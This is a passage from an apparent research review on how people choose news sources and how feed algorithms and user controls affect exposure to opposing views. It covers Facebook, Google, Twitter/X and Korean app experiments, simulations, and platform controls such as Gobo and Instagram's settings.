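| Page only | −0.058 | −0.049 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Page with slant information | −0.052 | −0.050 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Page with reliability information | −0.073 | −0.069 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| Reliability information without the page | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

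The page reduced slant with or without extra information. The average reduction across the three groups that saw it was 0.24 standard deviations, about half the difference between partisans' and independents' lists. Reliability rose significantly only when people saw both the page and the reliability scores. This fits the survey answers, in which participants showed a fair idea of which way outlets leaned but little idea of how reliable they were.

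### More sources from the other side

A list can move closer to the centre because its owner adds centrist outlets or outlets from the other side. Braghieri and colleagues distinguished between the two by also measuring the lists' extremeness, which barely changed (−0.005), so participants had mainly added opposing outlets.

Suppose a liberal reader follows six outlets, each with a slant of −0.5. The average slant is −0.5 and the extremeness is 0.5. If the reader adds Fox News (0.80) and Business Insider (−0.06), the average moves to −0.28, but the extremeness falls only to 0.48.

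Opposing outlets made up 2% of partisan participants' lists in the control group and nearly 8% among those who saw the page. The difference was 5 percentage points among Democrats and nearly 10 among Republicans. The definition of "opposing" is generous, since an outlet counted if its slant and the average slant of the person's original list fell on different sides of zero. AOL, with a slant of 0.01, was therefore an opposing outlet for a liberal. Five of the twelve standard outlets counted as opposing for a left-leaning reader and seven for a right-leaning one, which may help explain the larger difference among Republicans.

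Participants still preferred their own side. They began with about six outlets and added two, so the rise from 2% to 8% means that roughly one in four of the new outlets was an opposing one. If they had chosen at random from the twelve, the share would have been about two in five for left-leaning readers and more than half for right-leaning ones. However, they chose opposing outlets far more often than they had when their lists grew out of friends' posts and Facebook's suggestions.

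### How much of the change came from the menu

Participants seldom added outlets that the page had not offered. Only 6.3% of those who had seen the page without extra information did so in the following four weeks. In an earlier version of the paper, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) reported that people followed 17% of the outlets on the page and 0.1% of the other outlets in the researchers' database. The result therefore depends heavily on who chose the twelve outlets.

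To separate the effect of the menu from that of the participants' choices, the researchers simulated people who clicked at random. For each participant, a computer randomly picked as many of the twelve outlets on offer as that person had followed, then calculated the slant of the resulting list. The researchers repeated this a thousand times. The effect of the real choices on slant was far outside the range that random clicking produced. It also differed clearly from the effect in a second simulation, in which partisans clicked at random but only on outlets from their own side.

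By a rough calculation, someone with six outlets and an average slant of 0.45 who adds two at random from a menu centred on zero would, on average, lower that slant by about 0.11, to 0.34. Among people who saw only the page, the actual fall was about half that. A balanced menu pulls almost any one-sided list towards the centre, but participants' own preferences probably reduced the shift.

Choosing outlets brought people's lists closer to what they had said they wanted, but random clicking would have produced most of the improvement. According to the 2025 version, random clicking would have closed 9% of the gap in slant between the actual and ideal lists, while people who saw slant information closed 11%. For reliability, random clicking would have closed 6%, and people who saw reliability information closed 11%. Informed choice therefore mattered more for reliability than for slant. About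 nine tenths of each gap remained, partly because two new outlets can change a list of six only to a limited extent. The 2026 version compares the change with the best that participants could have achieved with the same number of clicks. For slant, people who saw only the page achieved 56% of that maximum.

The simulation can't fully replace an experiment that varies the menu, because every participant saw a balanced one. No one saw twelve mostly conservative outlets, twelve outlets that Facebook's own software would have suggested, or an empty search box. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that the suggestions people normally get are more partisan and less reliable, because people who choose from them end up with lists more partisan than they say they want. If they are right, the same one-click page could narrow people's news when a platform fills it with its usual recommendations. The menu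 also always had twelve outlets, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer one would bring back the preference for like-minded items that Fischer and colleagues found in the laboratory.

### Were participants pleasing the researchers?

People who know that researchers are watching may follow respectable outlets to make a good impression. To test this, Braghieri and colleagues showed another 310 participants the same page and reliability scores as the third group. Before these participants made their choices, the researchers gave up access to their accounts and said they would no longer see which pages the participants followed. Participants could revoke this access themselves. Four weeks later, the researchers unexpectedly asked for access again, and 99% of those who took the final survey agreed.

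These participants' lists had changed almost as much as those of people who knew they were being observed. Compared with the control group, their absolute average slant was 0.078 lower and their reliability 1.8 points higher, while the observed participants' slant was 0.069 lower and their reliability 2.3 points higher. Chance could explain both differences between the two groups of participants, though a wish to please the researchers could account for perhaps a quarter of the gain in reliability.

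Hiding choices from the researchers removes only one source of pressure, because a score next to each outlet still shows participants which choice looks good. Braghieri and colleagues point out that a platform that introduced such scores would create the same pressure, so the effect on observed participants may better predict what would happen in practice.

The researchers also considered whether participants were just trying things out. Of those who followed new outlets, 86% already knew at least one of them. In the final survey, everyone who had seen the page saw it again and could undo their choices with a click, but they dropped only 5% of the outlets they had added. Four weeks is a short time, however, and people who rarely think about their lists are unlikely to notice soon that they dislike a new outlet.

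The sample did not resemble the American public. About 73% of participants were women, 94% were white, 62% had a college degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than three to one. The effects on slant were similar in most groups and remained when the researchers weighted the results to match the US population. But every participant already followed at least one news page and got some news from Facebook, so the findings may not apply to people who avoid news.

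### From following to reading

People don't necessarily read the outlets they follow, and Facebook decides which posts to show them. Braghieri and colleagues cite research in which pages that users followed supplied 41% of the news in their feeds. To see whether new outlets changed what people read, the team paid some participants to install a browser extension that recorded their visits to news websites.

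The researchers compared everyone who saw the page with everyone in the control group, because people who chose to follow an outlet probably liked it more already. For each person in the control group, they worked out which twelve outlets the page would have shown. The chance that someone in the control group visited the website of a given one of these outlets in the next month was 9%, and it was about 2 percentage points higher among those who had seen the page. The page led people to follow about a fifth of the outlets it offered. The researchers attribute the whole rise to that fifth, which means that following an outlet raised the chance of visiting its site by about 10.5 points, more than doubling it.

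This method assumes that the page affected visits only by leading people to follow outlets. If just seeing the name of The Wall Street Journal reminded someone to visit its website, the estimated effect of following is too high. But the extension worked only on computers, so it missed anything people read on their phones.

The evidence on reading the other side is weaker. In the control group, 4% of partisan participants visited at least one opposing website that month. The share was higher among those who saw the page, but the difference could have been due to chance. The share rose clearly, by about 7 percentage points, only in the group that also saw slant information, and Braghieri and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from so few people. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, had already found that randomly offering people subscriptions to liberal or conservative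 outlets on Facebook changed the slant of the news sites they visited.

Participants who had seen the page reported slightly more trust in the news on Facebook at the end. The researchers did not measure political attitudes because the experiment was too small to detect a change in them. Its results show that people given a balanced menu will choose a wider set of outlets, but not whether this changes their opinions. Jo's experiment measured opinions directly.

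### An app with chosen or random outlets

*Selective Exposure and Political Polarization* (Jo, 2019) describes, in a public trial registry, an experiment with an app that gave South Korean users one article a day about a political issue. For the first five days, everyone got random articles from random outlets. After that, the app still picked each day's issue at random, but some users could choose the outlet, while the others continued to get random articles. The app also regularly asked users for their own positions on eight issues. They answered by moving a marker along a bar from 0 to 1, and Jo counted only 0 and 1 as extreme positions.

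The experiment was smaller than popular accounts suggest. Northeastern University's *Social media echo chambers aren’t making the US more politically polarized* describes more than 1,400 participants, half of whom chose their outlets. According to the registry, Jo's comparison of people with and without a choice covers 367 users. Of these, 97 chose outlets by name, 42 saw the outlets' political positions but not their names, and 228 had no choice. The figure of 1,420 users comes from a separate analysis of how people's positions changed after they read single articles.

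Users who could choose mostly picked outlets that shared their politics. In his 2018 MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays in political economy of media and communication*, Jo reports that these users changed their opinions more than users given random articles and were less likely to hold extreme views. One would expect the opposite result from Sunstein's argument about self-selected news.

Jo's explanation is that readers can correct for the bias of outlets they know. He told Northeastern University that a liberal who reads The New York Times knows roughly how it leans and can allow for that on a new topic, but would find it hard to separate facts from politics in a Fox News report. Readers in Suen's model also gain from a newspaper that leans their way, but in Jo's account the gain comes from knowing how much to discount its reporting.

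Some invented numbers show how this could make people less extreme. Suppose the evidence on a policy supports a position of 0.6, and a reader starts at 1. The reader's usual newspaper always exaggerates by 0.2 in the reader's direction, so it argues for 0.8. The reader knows this habit and takes the article as evidence for 0.6. An unfamiliar newspaper from the other side exaggerates by 0.2 in the opposite direction and argues for 0.4. The reader doesn't know how much to correct that figure and so gives it less weight. A standard rule for combining a belief with new evidence is

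new position = old position + v / (v + u) × (evidence − old position)

where v is the reader's uncertainty about their own position and u is their uncertainty about the source, both measured as variances. Let v be 0.04, and let u be 0.01 for the familiar newspaper and 0.16 for the unfamiliar one. The familiar article then gets a weight of 0.8 and moves the reader from 1 to 0.68. The unfamiliar one gets a weight of 0.2 and moves the reader only to 0.88, although what it argues is further from the reader's starting point.

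Jo used the five days of random articles to test this account, since they made some users more familiar with certain outlets by chance, whatever their tastes. He reports that this familiarity helped readers adjust for an outlet's bias, so they learned more and held less extreme views. This is the best evidence for his explanation because it separates the effect of knowing an outlet from that of liking it.

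### Other explanations for Jo's result

People may read more attentively when they have picked the article themselves, which would also produce larger changes of opinion, even if they knew nothing about the outlet. The 42 users who chose without seeing outlet names could have provided a test of this, because they had a choice but few clues to which outlets they knew. But a programming error made the app show almost every outlet as centrist, so these users had little basis for choosing, and there were too few of them to settle the question.

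Random articles may also have provoked people. A reader who gets a hostile article without asking for it may think of objections and end up more certain. The random group would then look more extreme because of the articles' content rather than the outlets' unfamiliarity. Jo's test of familiarity counts against this as the whole explanation, but both effects could be present.

Users also left the app quickly, and the people who stayed may have differed between the groups. If politically moderate users grew tired of random articles and left, the random group would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind. The group sizes show no clear sign of this. If users had been equally likely to end up in each of Jo's seven original groups, the three combined groups should have contained about 105, 52 and 210 users instead of 97, 42 and 228. Chance alone would produce a difference that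 large about one time in eight. But even matching the expected sizes would not prove that the same kinds of people stayed in each group.

The measure of extremeness is also narrow. It would count a user who moved from 0.95 to 1 as having become extreme, but not one who moved from 0.5 to 0.95. The experiment had no group that read no articles, so it can show that people who chose like-minded outlets were less extreme than people who got a random mixture, but not that choosing those outlets made them more moderate than they would have been without the app. Jo registered the trial after finishing the analysis, although he had filed a plan with MIT's ethics committee beforehand.

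The explanation may not fully apply in the United States. Braghieri and colleagues asked participants to rate six well-known outlets, including Fox News and The New York Times, and found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on their ranking from left to right. Americans therefore seem to know which way the other side's main outlets lean, even if they can't tell by how much.

They disagreed far more about reliability. Democrats rated an outlet about 10 points less reliable, and Republicans about 9, for every half point further from their own side it seemed to be on the slant scale. So readers may dismiss an opposing outlet because they distrust it, not because they can't judge its bias. More familiarity with the outlet would help them judge its bias but wouldn't necessarily make them trust it.

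A longer experiment in Türkiye also makes it hard to treat Jo's result as a general rule. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) gave people access to outlets from the other side for seven months and found some ideological moderation. Seven months is long enough for people to get used to an unfamiliar outlet, which Jo's users had little chance to do in about two weeks with the app.

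### One outlet a day or a whole list

Jo's users picked like-minded outlets, while the Facebook users widened their lists, and the form of the choice may explain much of this difference. Jo's users had to choose one outlet for the day's article, so reading the other side meant giving up their own. Facebook users could follow as many outlets as they liked and already had a list that leaned their way, so they could add an opposing outlet without removing any. This fits Garrett and Resnick's claim that people crave agreement more than they avoid disagreement. But the two groups also lived in different countries and used different kinds of tool, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

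A news assistant that asks "Which source do you want for this story?" every time puts readers in the position of Jo's users, while an app that asks them once to choose a set of outlets from a varied menu puts them in the position of the Facebook users. The app would probably produce a wider selection, but its effect on opinions is unknown, since Braghieri and colleagues didn't measure attitudes and Jo didn't let anyone build a list.

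## What people are shown and what they open

In the Facebook experiment on choosing outlets, participants who saw the balanced page followed more opposing outlets, but the evidence that they read them was much weaker. A setting can show readers more opposing articles without changing what they open, because they still choose from the list.

The effect of that further selection depends on how often the reader opens an opposing item compared with a like-minded one. Suppose a list has 20 items and 8 of them, or 40%, are opposing. The reader opens half of the 12 like-minded items and a quarter of the 8 opposing ones, which makes six and two. Only 25% of what the reader opens is opposing. In general, if q is the opposing share of the list and k is the rate at which the reader opens opposing items relative to like-minded ones,

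opposing share of what the reader opens = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

| Opposing items, compared with like-minded ones | 20% of the list opposing | 40% of the list opposing | 60% of the list opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened equally often (k = 1) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Opened half as often (k = 0.5) | 11% | 25% | 43% |
| Opened a fifth as often (k = 0.2) | 5% | 12% | 23% |

If k stays at one half, meaning a reader is half as likely to open an opposing article as a like-minded one, then moving the slider from 20% to 40% opposing articles raises their share of what the reader opens from 11% to 25%. But k can fall when the list changes. A reader who has time for nine articles a day and always picks eight like-minded ones and one opposing one stays at 11% at any slider setting.

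Estimating k requires a record of what appeared on the screen and a record of what the person opened. Platforms have both in their logs but rarely share them. Outside researchers can ask participants to install a browser extension that saves a copy of each page. Researchers can also collect the posts a feed would have shown, ask people about each one, and re-rank the posts to see what a different rule would have selected.

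### Facebook's logs

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) used the platform's logs to track hard news, such as politics and world affairs, among 10.1 million US users who stated a political leaning on their profiles. Over six months, these users had about 3.8 billion chances to see a hard news story shared by a friend. These stories appeared on their screens about 903 million times, and the users clicked on them 59 million times.

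If the stories had come from random users, about 45% of those reaching liberals and 40% of those reaching conservatives would have been from the opposing side. Among the stories that friends shared, the figures were 24% and 35%. Facebook's ranking then made an opposing story less likely to appear than a like-minded one, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. Liberals were also 6% less likely to click on an opposing story that they saw than on a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17% less likely. AFP (2015) reported that, on average, opposing stories made up 28.9% of the hard news people saw on Facebook and 24.9% of the hard news they clicked on. By the formula above, k is roughly 0.8.

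Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limits exposure to opposing content more than algorithms do. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking had a slightly larger effect than users' own clicks. The ranking also partly reflected users' choices, since it took into account which sites they had clicked on before.

The main criticism of the study is that its users were unusual. The researchers' follow-up note, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), reports that only 25% of active US adults on Facebook gave a political leaning on their profiles, and these people used the site more than others. Within the sample, those with weaker leanings had more opposing content at every stage, so the figures may not hold for people with milder politics. The researchers also worked for Facebook, as Quartz pointed out when it covered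 a later study of Google.

### Google Search

Robertson and colleagues published that later study in *Nature* in 2023. They collected data through a browser extension, without Google's help, and counted a result as followed if the participant visited it within a minute of the search. The extension also recorded other browsing, including typed addresses and switches between tabs.

According to Northeastern University, the study covered 275 participants and 102,114 search results in 2018, and 418 participants and 226,035 search results in 2020. Both waves took place around US elections. In 2018 the researchers recruited many strong partisans because earlier work had found that a small, mostly partisan group accounts for most visits to partisan and unreliable news. About 36% of that sample were strong Democrats and 27% were strong Republicans, compared with 27% and 13% in 2020.

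Participants' party identification had only a small and inconsistent relationship with how partisan or unreliable their search results were. The relationship was more consistent for the results they followed, and most consistent for everything they visited. Strong Republicans visited significantly more unreliable news sites than independents in both waves, but strong Democrats did not.

Comparing the results people are shown with the results they follow isolates the effect of their own choices, because both come from the same page. The gap is wider in overall browsing partly because people also type in the addresses of partisan sites or open them from bookmarks, without seeing a list of alternatives. Balancing the list in a search engine or news app has no influence on those visits.

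Most of the small differences in what people were shown came from the search terms they used, which are a kind of selection criterion. In experiments by Leung and Urminsky, people's beliefs shaped their searches and narrowed the results. Both findings can be true because Robertson and colleagues scored whole websites. Two people who search for "benefits of rent control" and "harms of rent control" could get different articles from the same newspapers, and a score for each newspaper would not show the difference. The Robertson study is therefore good evidence that Google did not send partisans to different outlets, but weaker evidence that they saw the same arguments.

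The extension also saved only the first page of results, though most searchers don't go past that page. It worked only on desktop computers, and many people now read news on their phones.

When a conversational assistant combines its sources into one answer, the reader has no list of links to choose from. Robertson and colleagues observed people choosing after the search, but here readers would have to choose through the wording of their question or the settings.

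### Ranking posts by what people say they want

Clicks may not match what people would choose on reflection, so a feed that learns from stated preferences might give a fairer picture of what readers want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, built one for 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. Of the feeds in these studies, theirs is the closest to one that follows a reader's own criteria.

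Each participant installed an extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and covered the screen while it worked so they would not see the posts yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from the accounts the participant followed, which formed the *chronological feed*. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and judged whether each one was political, where it stood from far left (−2) to far right (+2), how angry its author seemed, and whether it was hostile to people on the left or right. They also reported how each post made them feel about each side, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

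For the re-ranking, a post scored 1 if the participant answered "yes" to that last question, 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring posts became the *stated-preference feed*, with ties broken at random. The researchers preregistered their comparison of Twitter's algorithm with the chronological feed, but the re-ranking was exploratory.

They also tried a variant that subtracted 0.5 from a post's score if it was hostile to its author's political opponents. A hostile post the participant wanted then scored 0.5, below a civil post they wanted but above any post that left them indifferent. The variant therefore used hostility only to choose between posts the participant rated equally.

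The table compares the three feeds with the chronological one. The figures for the two re-ranked feeds come from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). All rows except the last are in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| | Twitter's algorithm | Stated-preference feed | Stated preference, less hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisanship (distance from the centre) | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
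| Hostility to the other side from the author's | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Share of political posts hostile to the reader's opponents | 34% | 33% | 17% |

Twitter's algorithm showed participants more partisan and more hostile posts than a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Participants also liked the algorithm's political posts less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The stated-preference feed removed most of the extra partisanship and hostility, but it was still slightly more partisan and hostile than the chronological feed.

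The stated-preference feed improved on Twitter's algorithm almost entirely by removing posts from the reader's opponents, including those that attacked the reader's own side. Posts attacking the opponents remained about as common, at 33% of political posts compared with 34% in Twitter's feed. Of the three feeds in the original comparison, the stated-preference feed had the largest share of posts from the reader's own side and the smallest share from the other. Participants' feelings towards the two sides after reading did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

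The measure of partisanship does not show which side's posts were removed. It counted a post as 0 if the participant considered it non-political. Like extremeness, it ignores direction, so removing opposing posts lowers it just as much as removing extreme posts from the reader's own side.

Milli and colleagues contrast their result with Facebook research by Amanda Agan and others, which defined people's own group by race or religion. In that research, ranking by stated preferences produced a smaller share of content from people's own group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking readers what they want will not remove it, and they may simply express it through a written instruction or a slider.

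### A pool of about twenty posts

The researchers warn that their re-ranking had very few posts to choose from. Each participant had about twenty posts, but an average of 2.35 appeared in both original feeds, leaving about eighteen distinct posts. A feed of ten therefore had to include more than half of them. Twitter's algorithm had also picked about half of the posts for engagement, so the opposing posts may have been unusually angry. Participants might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had included any.

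Suppose a participant's pool contains three opposing posts, all insulting. The participant says "no" to all three, and the stated-preference feed drops them. If the same participant instead rates 1,000 posts, 400 of them opposing, and wants 60% of the like-minded posts and 30% of the opposing ones, the feed can choose from 360 like-minded and 120 opposing posts. If it picks ten of these at random, 25% will be opposing on average, the same share as in the example of the 20-item list.

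But a large pool could make the feed more one-sided. A small pool forces the feed to include some posts that the participant doesn't much want, and some of those may be opposing. A pool of 1,000 posts has enough wanted ones to fill every place. If participants felt only mildly positive about opposing posts, a rule that ranked posts by how strongly people wanted them, instead of sorting them into three levels, could fill all ten places with like-minded ones. It is therefore unknown whether a larger pool would make feeds on a real platform more or less one-sided.

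The variant that penalised hostility is more encouraging. Even with this small pool, participants wanted its posts about as much as those in the ordinary stated-preference feed, with an average score of 0.90 compared with 0.89. It also halved the share of political posts that attacked the reader's opponents and avoided the increase in posts from the reader's own side. However, a less hostile feed does not necessarily show more opposing posts, and the researchers, not the participants, chose the penalty.

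The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and about 77% of them leaned left. They rated each post once, when asked, and the researchers did not record which posts they would have opened. The experiment therefore compares two ways of deciding what to show and can't provide a value for k.

### Opening a post to argue with it

Even records of how people engage with posts can be hard to interpret, because people engage for different reasons. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared the values participants said they held, such as tradition or care for others, with the values expressed in posts.

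Posts from the accounts that participants followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones X's algorithm promoted had a weak negative correlation of −0.15. Likes and reposts matched people's values much better than replies did. Among Democrats, the correlation was 0.41 for reposts, 0.25 for likes and −0.07 for replies, which suggests that some people reply to posts to object to them.

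Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Arguing in replies can therefore bring more of the same content into a feed. The evidence on individual behaviour is thin, covering only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and the researchers say a causal test is still needed. Their scale also measures values rather than political slant.

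If the account is right, a feed that learns from engagement may show opposing posts partly because they annoy the reader. A reader who replaced it with their own criteria would see less from the other side, including fewer of its most irritating posts, and might be happier. This fits the result of the Twitter re-ranking, and it means that more opposing content in an engagement-based feed isn't always a sign of openness.

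### Simulating a change to the feed

Experiments on individuals can't easily show what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed at once. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) presents a method for estimating this that treats exposure and engagement as separate stages, and applies it to Italian political Twitter from 2018 to 2022.

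Their data consist of posts by politicians, parties and news outlets, and the retweets those posts received. After they removed accounts and users that were not active every month, each month had 75 to 90 such accounts and about 7,400 to 9,400 users. For each user and account, the model calculates

expected retweets = v × q × p

where v is the number of posts the user sees in the month, q is the share of them that comes from this account, and p is the chance that the user retweets a post from it after seeing it. In the model, v rises with the user's retweets in the previous month. The share q rises with how often the account posts and how much similar users retweeted it. The chance p depends on what fraction of the account's posts the user retweeted the month before.

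The earlier example is a simple case of this equation. Suppose a user sees 60 posts from a like-minded account and 40 from an opposing one, and retweets 20% of the like-minded posts and 10% of the opposing ones. The user then retweets 12 like-minded posts and 4 opposing ones, so the opposing account gets 25% of the retweets. Changing the feed alters q, and a warning or prompt that makes people think before sharing alters p.

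To measure *attention diversity*, Pisani and colleagues calculate how many accounts a user effectively retweets. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the shares of the user's retweets that go to each account, then

effective number of accounts = 1 / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

The user with shares of 75% and 25% has an effective number of 1 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 1.6. With an even split it would be 2. Dividing the effective number by the number of accounts in the data gives a score between 0 and 1, so with 80 accounts this user would score 0.02.

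The researchers simulated a switch to a chronological feed that shows users only the accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts post. Attention diversity rose in every simulation, by 0.012 on average. With 75 to 90 accounts, that equals about one extra account per user. The model compresses differences in diversity to about 56% of their real size, so the true gain could be nearer two accounts. Users made 1.5 fewer retweets a month on average. The simulated audiences of different accounts also overlapped more, and did so in 86% of the simulations even when only a tenth of users got the new feed.

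By contrast, simulated prompts against misinformation slightly reduced attention diversity. The prompts applied only to sources that Italian authorities and fact-checkers had classed as questionable, while the chronological feed affected every account, so the feed had an advantage in the comparison. Pisani and colleagues also designed a change that gave less weight to frequent posters and more to what dissimilar users retweet. It raised retweets by 3.8 per user but diversity by only 0.001, or less than a tenth of an account.

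The model is of limited use for studying opposing views. If a simulated user didn't retweet an account last month, p is zero, so the user will never retweet it this month, however often the feed shows it. The gain from the chronological feed therefore comes entirely from users spreading their attention more evenly among accounts they already like. Attention diversity also ignores politics, since a user who divides their retweets equally among four left-wing newspapers scores the same as one who divides them equally among four newspapers from across the spectrum.

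The researchers also did not observe what users saw, and had to infer it from retweets alone. Someone who sees 100 posts from an account and retweets 5% of them leaves the same record as someone who sees 10 and retweets half. Only the model's assumptions about v, q and p separate the two cases. The model predicted a month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did in 54 of 55 months, all except March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. This supports the model as a description of retweeting but does not directly test the exposure stage.

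The model also treats each month separately, so a change in what people see cannot alter whom they follow later. Pisani and colleagues describe a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and others in which users who got the algorithm's feed began to follow conservative activist accounts, and kept following them after switching to a chronological feed. What people appear to have chosen can therefore partly reflect what a platform showed them earlier.

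### Opening what one has asked for

No participant in any of these studies could adjust a setting. Facebook, Google and Twitter arranged what people saw, Milli and colleagues did the re-ranking themselves, and Pisani and colleagues assigned the chronological feed to simulated users at random. Real users who turn on a chronological feed may differ from those who don't.

The studies therefore provide no value of k for a list that readers have set up themselves. It could be higher than for an ordinary feed, because someone who has asked for opposing articles presumably has a reason to read them. It could also be lower if people move the slider to the centre because they feel they ought to, but keep opening the same kinds of articles as before. If 40% of the articles in a list are opposing, they make up 40% of what the reader opens when k = 1, but only 12% when k = 0.2.

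Measuring how a slant setting affects what people are shown and what they open would require a news app with a working setting that records the articles listed and the clicks, before and after the reader changes it. The Facebook outlet experiment came closest, but it did not record which posts appeared in people's feeds, so it can't distinguish readers who ignored opposing articles from readers who were never shown them.

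## How people use the controls they are given

Several large platforms now let users adjust their feeds. Researchers have asked readers which settings they want and compared people who had feed controls with people who did not.

### What readers say they want

For *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (2019), Harambam, Makhortykh and colleagues held four focus groups in February 2019 with 21 Dutch news readers aged 20 to 65. The readers saw a mock news site filled with placeholder text, so that they would discuss the controls and not the news. They could adjust the recommender's input with topic sliders, shown beside a summary of their past reading. They could also pick one of six algorithms or re-sort the finished list with a filter.

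Three of the algorithms were the "Explorer", which offered unfamiliar news, the "Wizard", which offered surprises, and the "Diplomat", which offered news "from the other ideological side". Participants were enthusiastic about choosing an algorithm, and several saw it as a way to read beyond their usual news. One worried that people would pick news only from their own circles. Another replied that they would at least be choosing to enter a filter bubble "instead of unwittingly being pushed in". This exchange resembles the disagreement between Sunstein and Pariser.

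The participants also doubted that they would use the controls often. One said that opening a menu every time would be "one click too far", and another expected to choose an algorithm on a Saturday afternoon but not on a weekday. One participant would use the controls only if there were a very large number of articles, and another pointed out that a filter does little to a short list.

The Diplomat's label was a poor description of the rule behind it. One participant asked how the Diplomat would know their political leaning, but the prototype had no information about anyone's politics. It alternated between articles popular with people whose reading history was similar to the user's and articles popular with people whose history was different. For a reader of political news, a "dissimilar" reader might be a sports fan with the same political opinions.

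Instagram users have expressed similar wishes. In *I Want to Hear Things From the Other Side*, Khan and Webb (2026) surveyed 73 UK viewers of short videos, 52 of whom mainly used Instagram Reels. Among these Reels users, 30 felt that they saw only content that matched their views, 44 wanted more diverse viewpoints and 45 wanted more control over recommendations. In interviews with ten heavy users, one suggested a "temperature slider" to set how random the feed is. Another said that Instagram knew which side they were on and showed them only creators from that side.

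Khan and Webb then designed a mock-up with a "Diverse Feed" switch, which users could turn on for everything or for one category, such as politics. When an unfamiliar video appeared, a prompt let them choose whether to add more like it. Ten people tried the mock-up and gave it an average of 77 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about ease of use.

Studies like these are good at showing which controls people understand and why they might ignore them, but they provide little evidence of how often people would use a control, or in which direction. Saying yes to "more diverse viewpoints" in a survey sounds better than saying no, and nobody in either study had to give up an agreeable article or video to make room for an opposing one. Khan and Webb also measured whether people felt that their feeds were one-sided, not whether the feeds were. Harambam and colleagues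 acknowledge that talking about a control differs from using it, and they sought a range of opinions, not an estimate of how common each one is.

### Gobo's politics slider

In 2017, Ethan Zuckerman and others at the MIT Media Lab released Gobo, a public website that combined a person's Twitter and Facebook posts in one feed and offered a slider for widening political news. According to Zuckerman's launch post, most of Gobo's sliders removed posts, such as rude ones or those from brands. For the politics slider, users first chose the set of news publications closest to their own reading. Moving it from "my perspective" to "lots of perspectives" then added stories from outlets they probably did not read.

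Adding opposing posts to a feed changes the mixture less than replacing like-minded posts with them, but it lets the user keep every like-minded post. Suppose a feed has 50 posts, five of them opposing. Adding ten opposing posts raises the opposing share from 10% to 25% (15 out of 60), while replacing ten like-minded posts with opposing ones raises it to 30% (15 out of 50). If Garrett and Resnick are right, users should object less to the longer feed.

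Gobo's designers later changed the slider so that users could add accounts from the American left, right or centre, as Bhargava, Chung and colleagues (2019) describe in *Gobo*. The original slider could only widen a feed, but the new one also let a conservative add more conservative accounts.

Bhargava and colleagues sent a survey to Gobo's more than 7,000 registered users, and 137 of them, about 2%, answered. Around 65% of the respondents' main complaints about social media concerned a lack of control, as one would expect from people who had signed up for a tool that promised control and chosen to answer questions about it. The researchers describe the survey as a pilot with a limited population. They report no figures on where people set the politics rule, so Gobo provides no evidence on whether users widened or narrowed their news.

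Low use would also have been hard to interpret. At launch, Gobo showed tweets about three hours late, and Facebook let it display posts from public pages but not from friends.

### Controls in current products

Zuckerman wrote that his team would celebrate if a big platform adopted some of Gobo's ideas. Platforms have since added user controls, but the best-known controls work by topic, outlet or account and have no slider for perspectives.

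Instagram's "Your Algorithm" panel lists topics the software has linked to a user based on what they watched and liked. Users can remove topics or add new ones (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*). Instagram extended the feature to its main feed in June 2026, but users still could not ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has said the company is working on easier ways to reach the panel, such as pulling down the home screen. This would address the Dutch participants' complaint about menus.

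In December 2026, Instagram began to let American teenagers turn off recommendations and see posts only from accounts they follow, newest first. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can make this the default, and teenagers who have opted out can still open the recommended feed (Hutchinson, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, 2026). The change is part of an $18 billion settlement that Meta, Instagram's owner, reached with US states in August (ABC News, *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough*, 2026). Adults don't have the option, according to the headline of Bell's later article, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (2026).

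With Google's preferred sources, a reader names publications, and Google shows their articles more often among the top stories in its search results. News sites encourage this. Social Media Today, for example, has an "Add us on Google" button beside Hutchinson's articles. Readers who see such a button are already on the outlet's page, so lists built this way probably consist of outlets people already read. By contrast, the balanced menu that Braghieri and colleagues gave Facebook users also included outlets unfamiliar to them.

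Bluesky lets users choose among feeds that other people have built, much as the Dutch participants chose among algorithms. Users with some skill can build their own, and research prototypes such as Bonsai build feeds from a written description. This openness has also let academics test feeds without a platform's help, according to Northwestern University's (2026) account of a study around the 2024 US election.

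| Control | What the user sets | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
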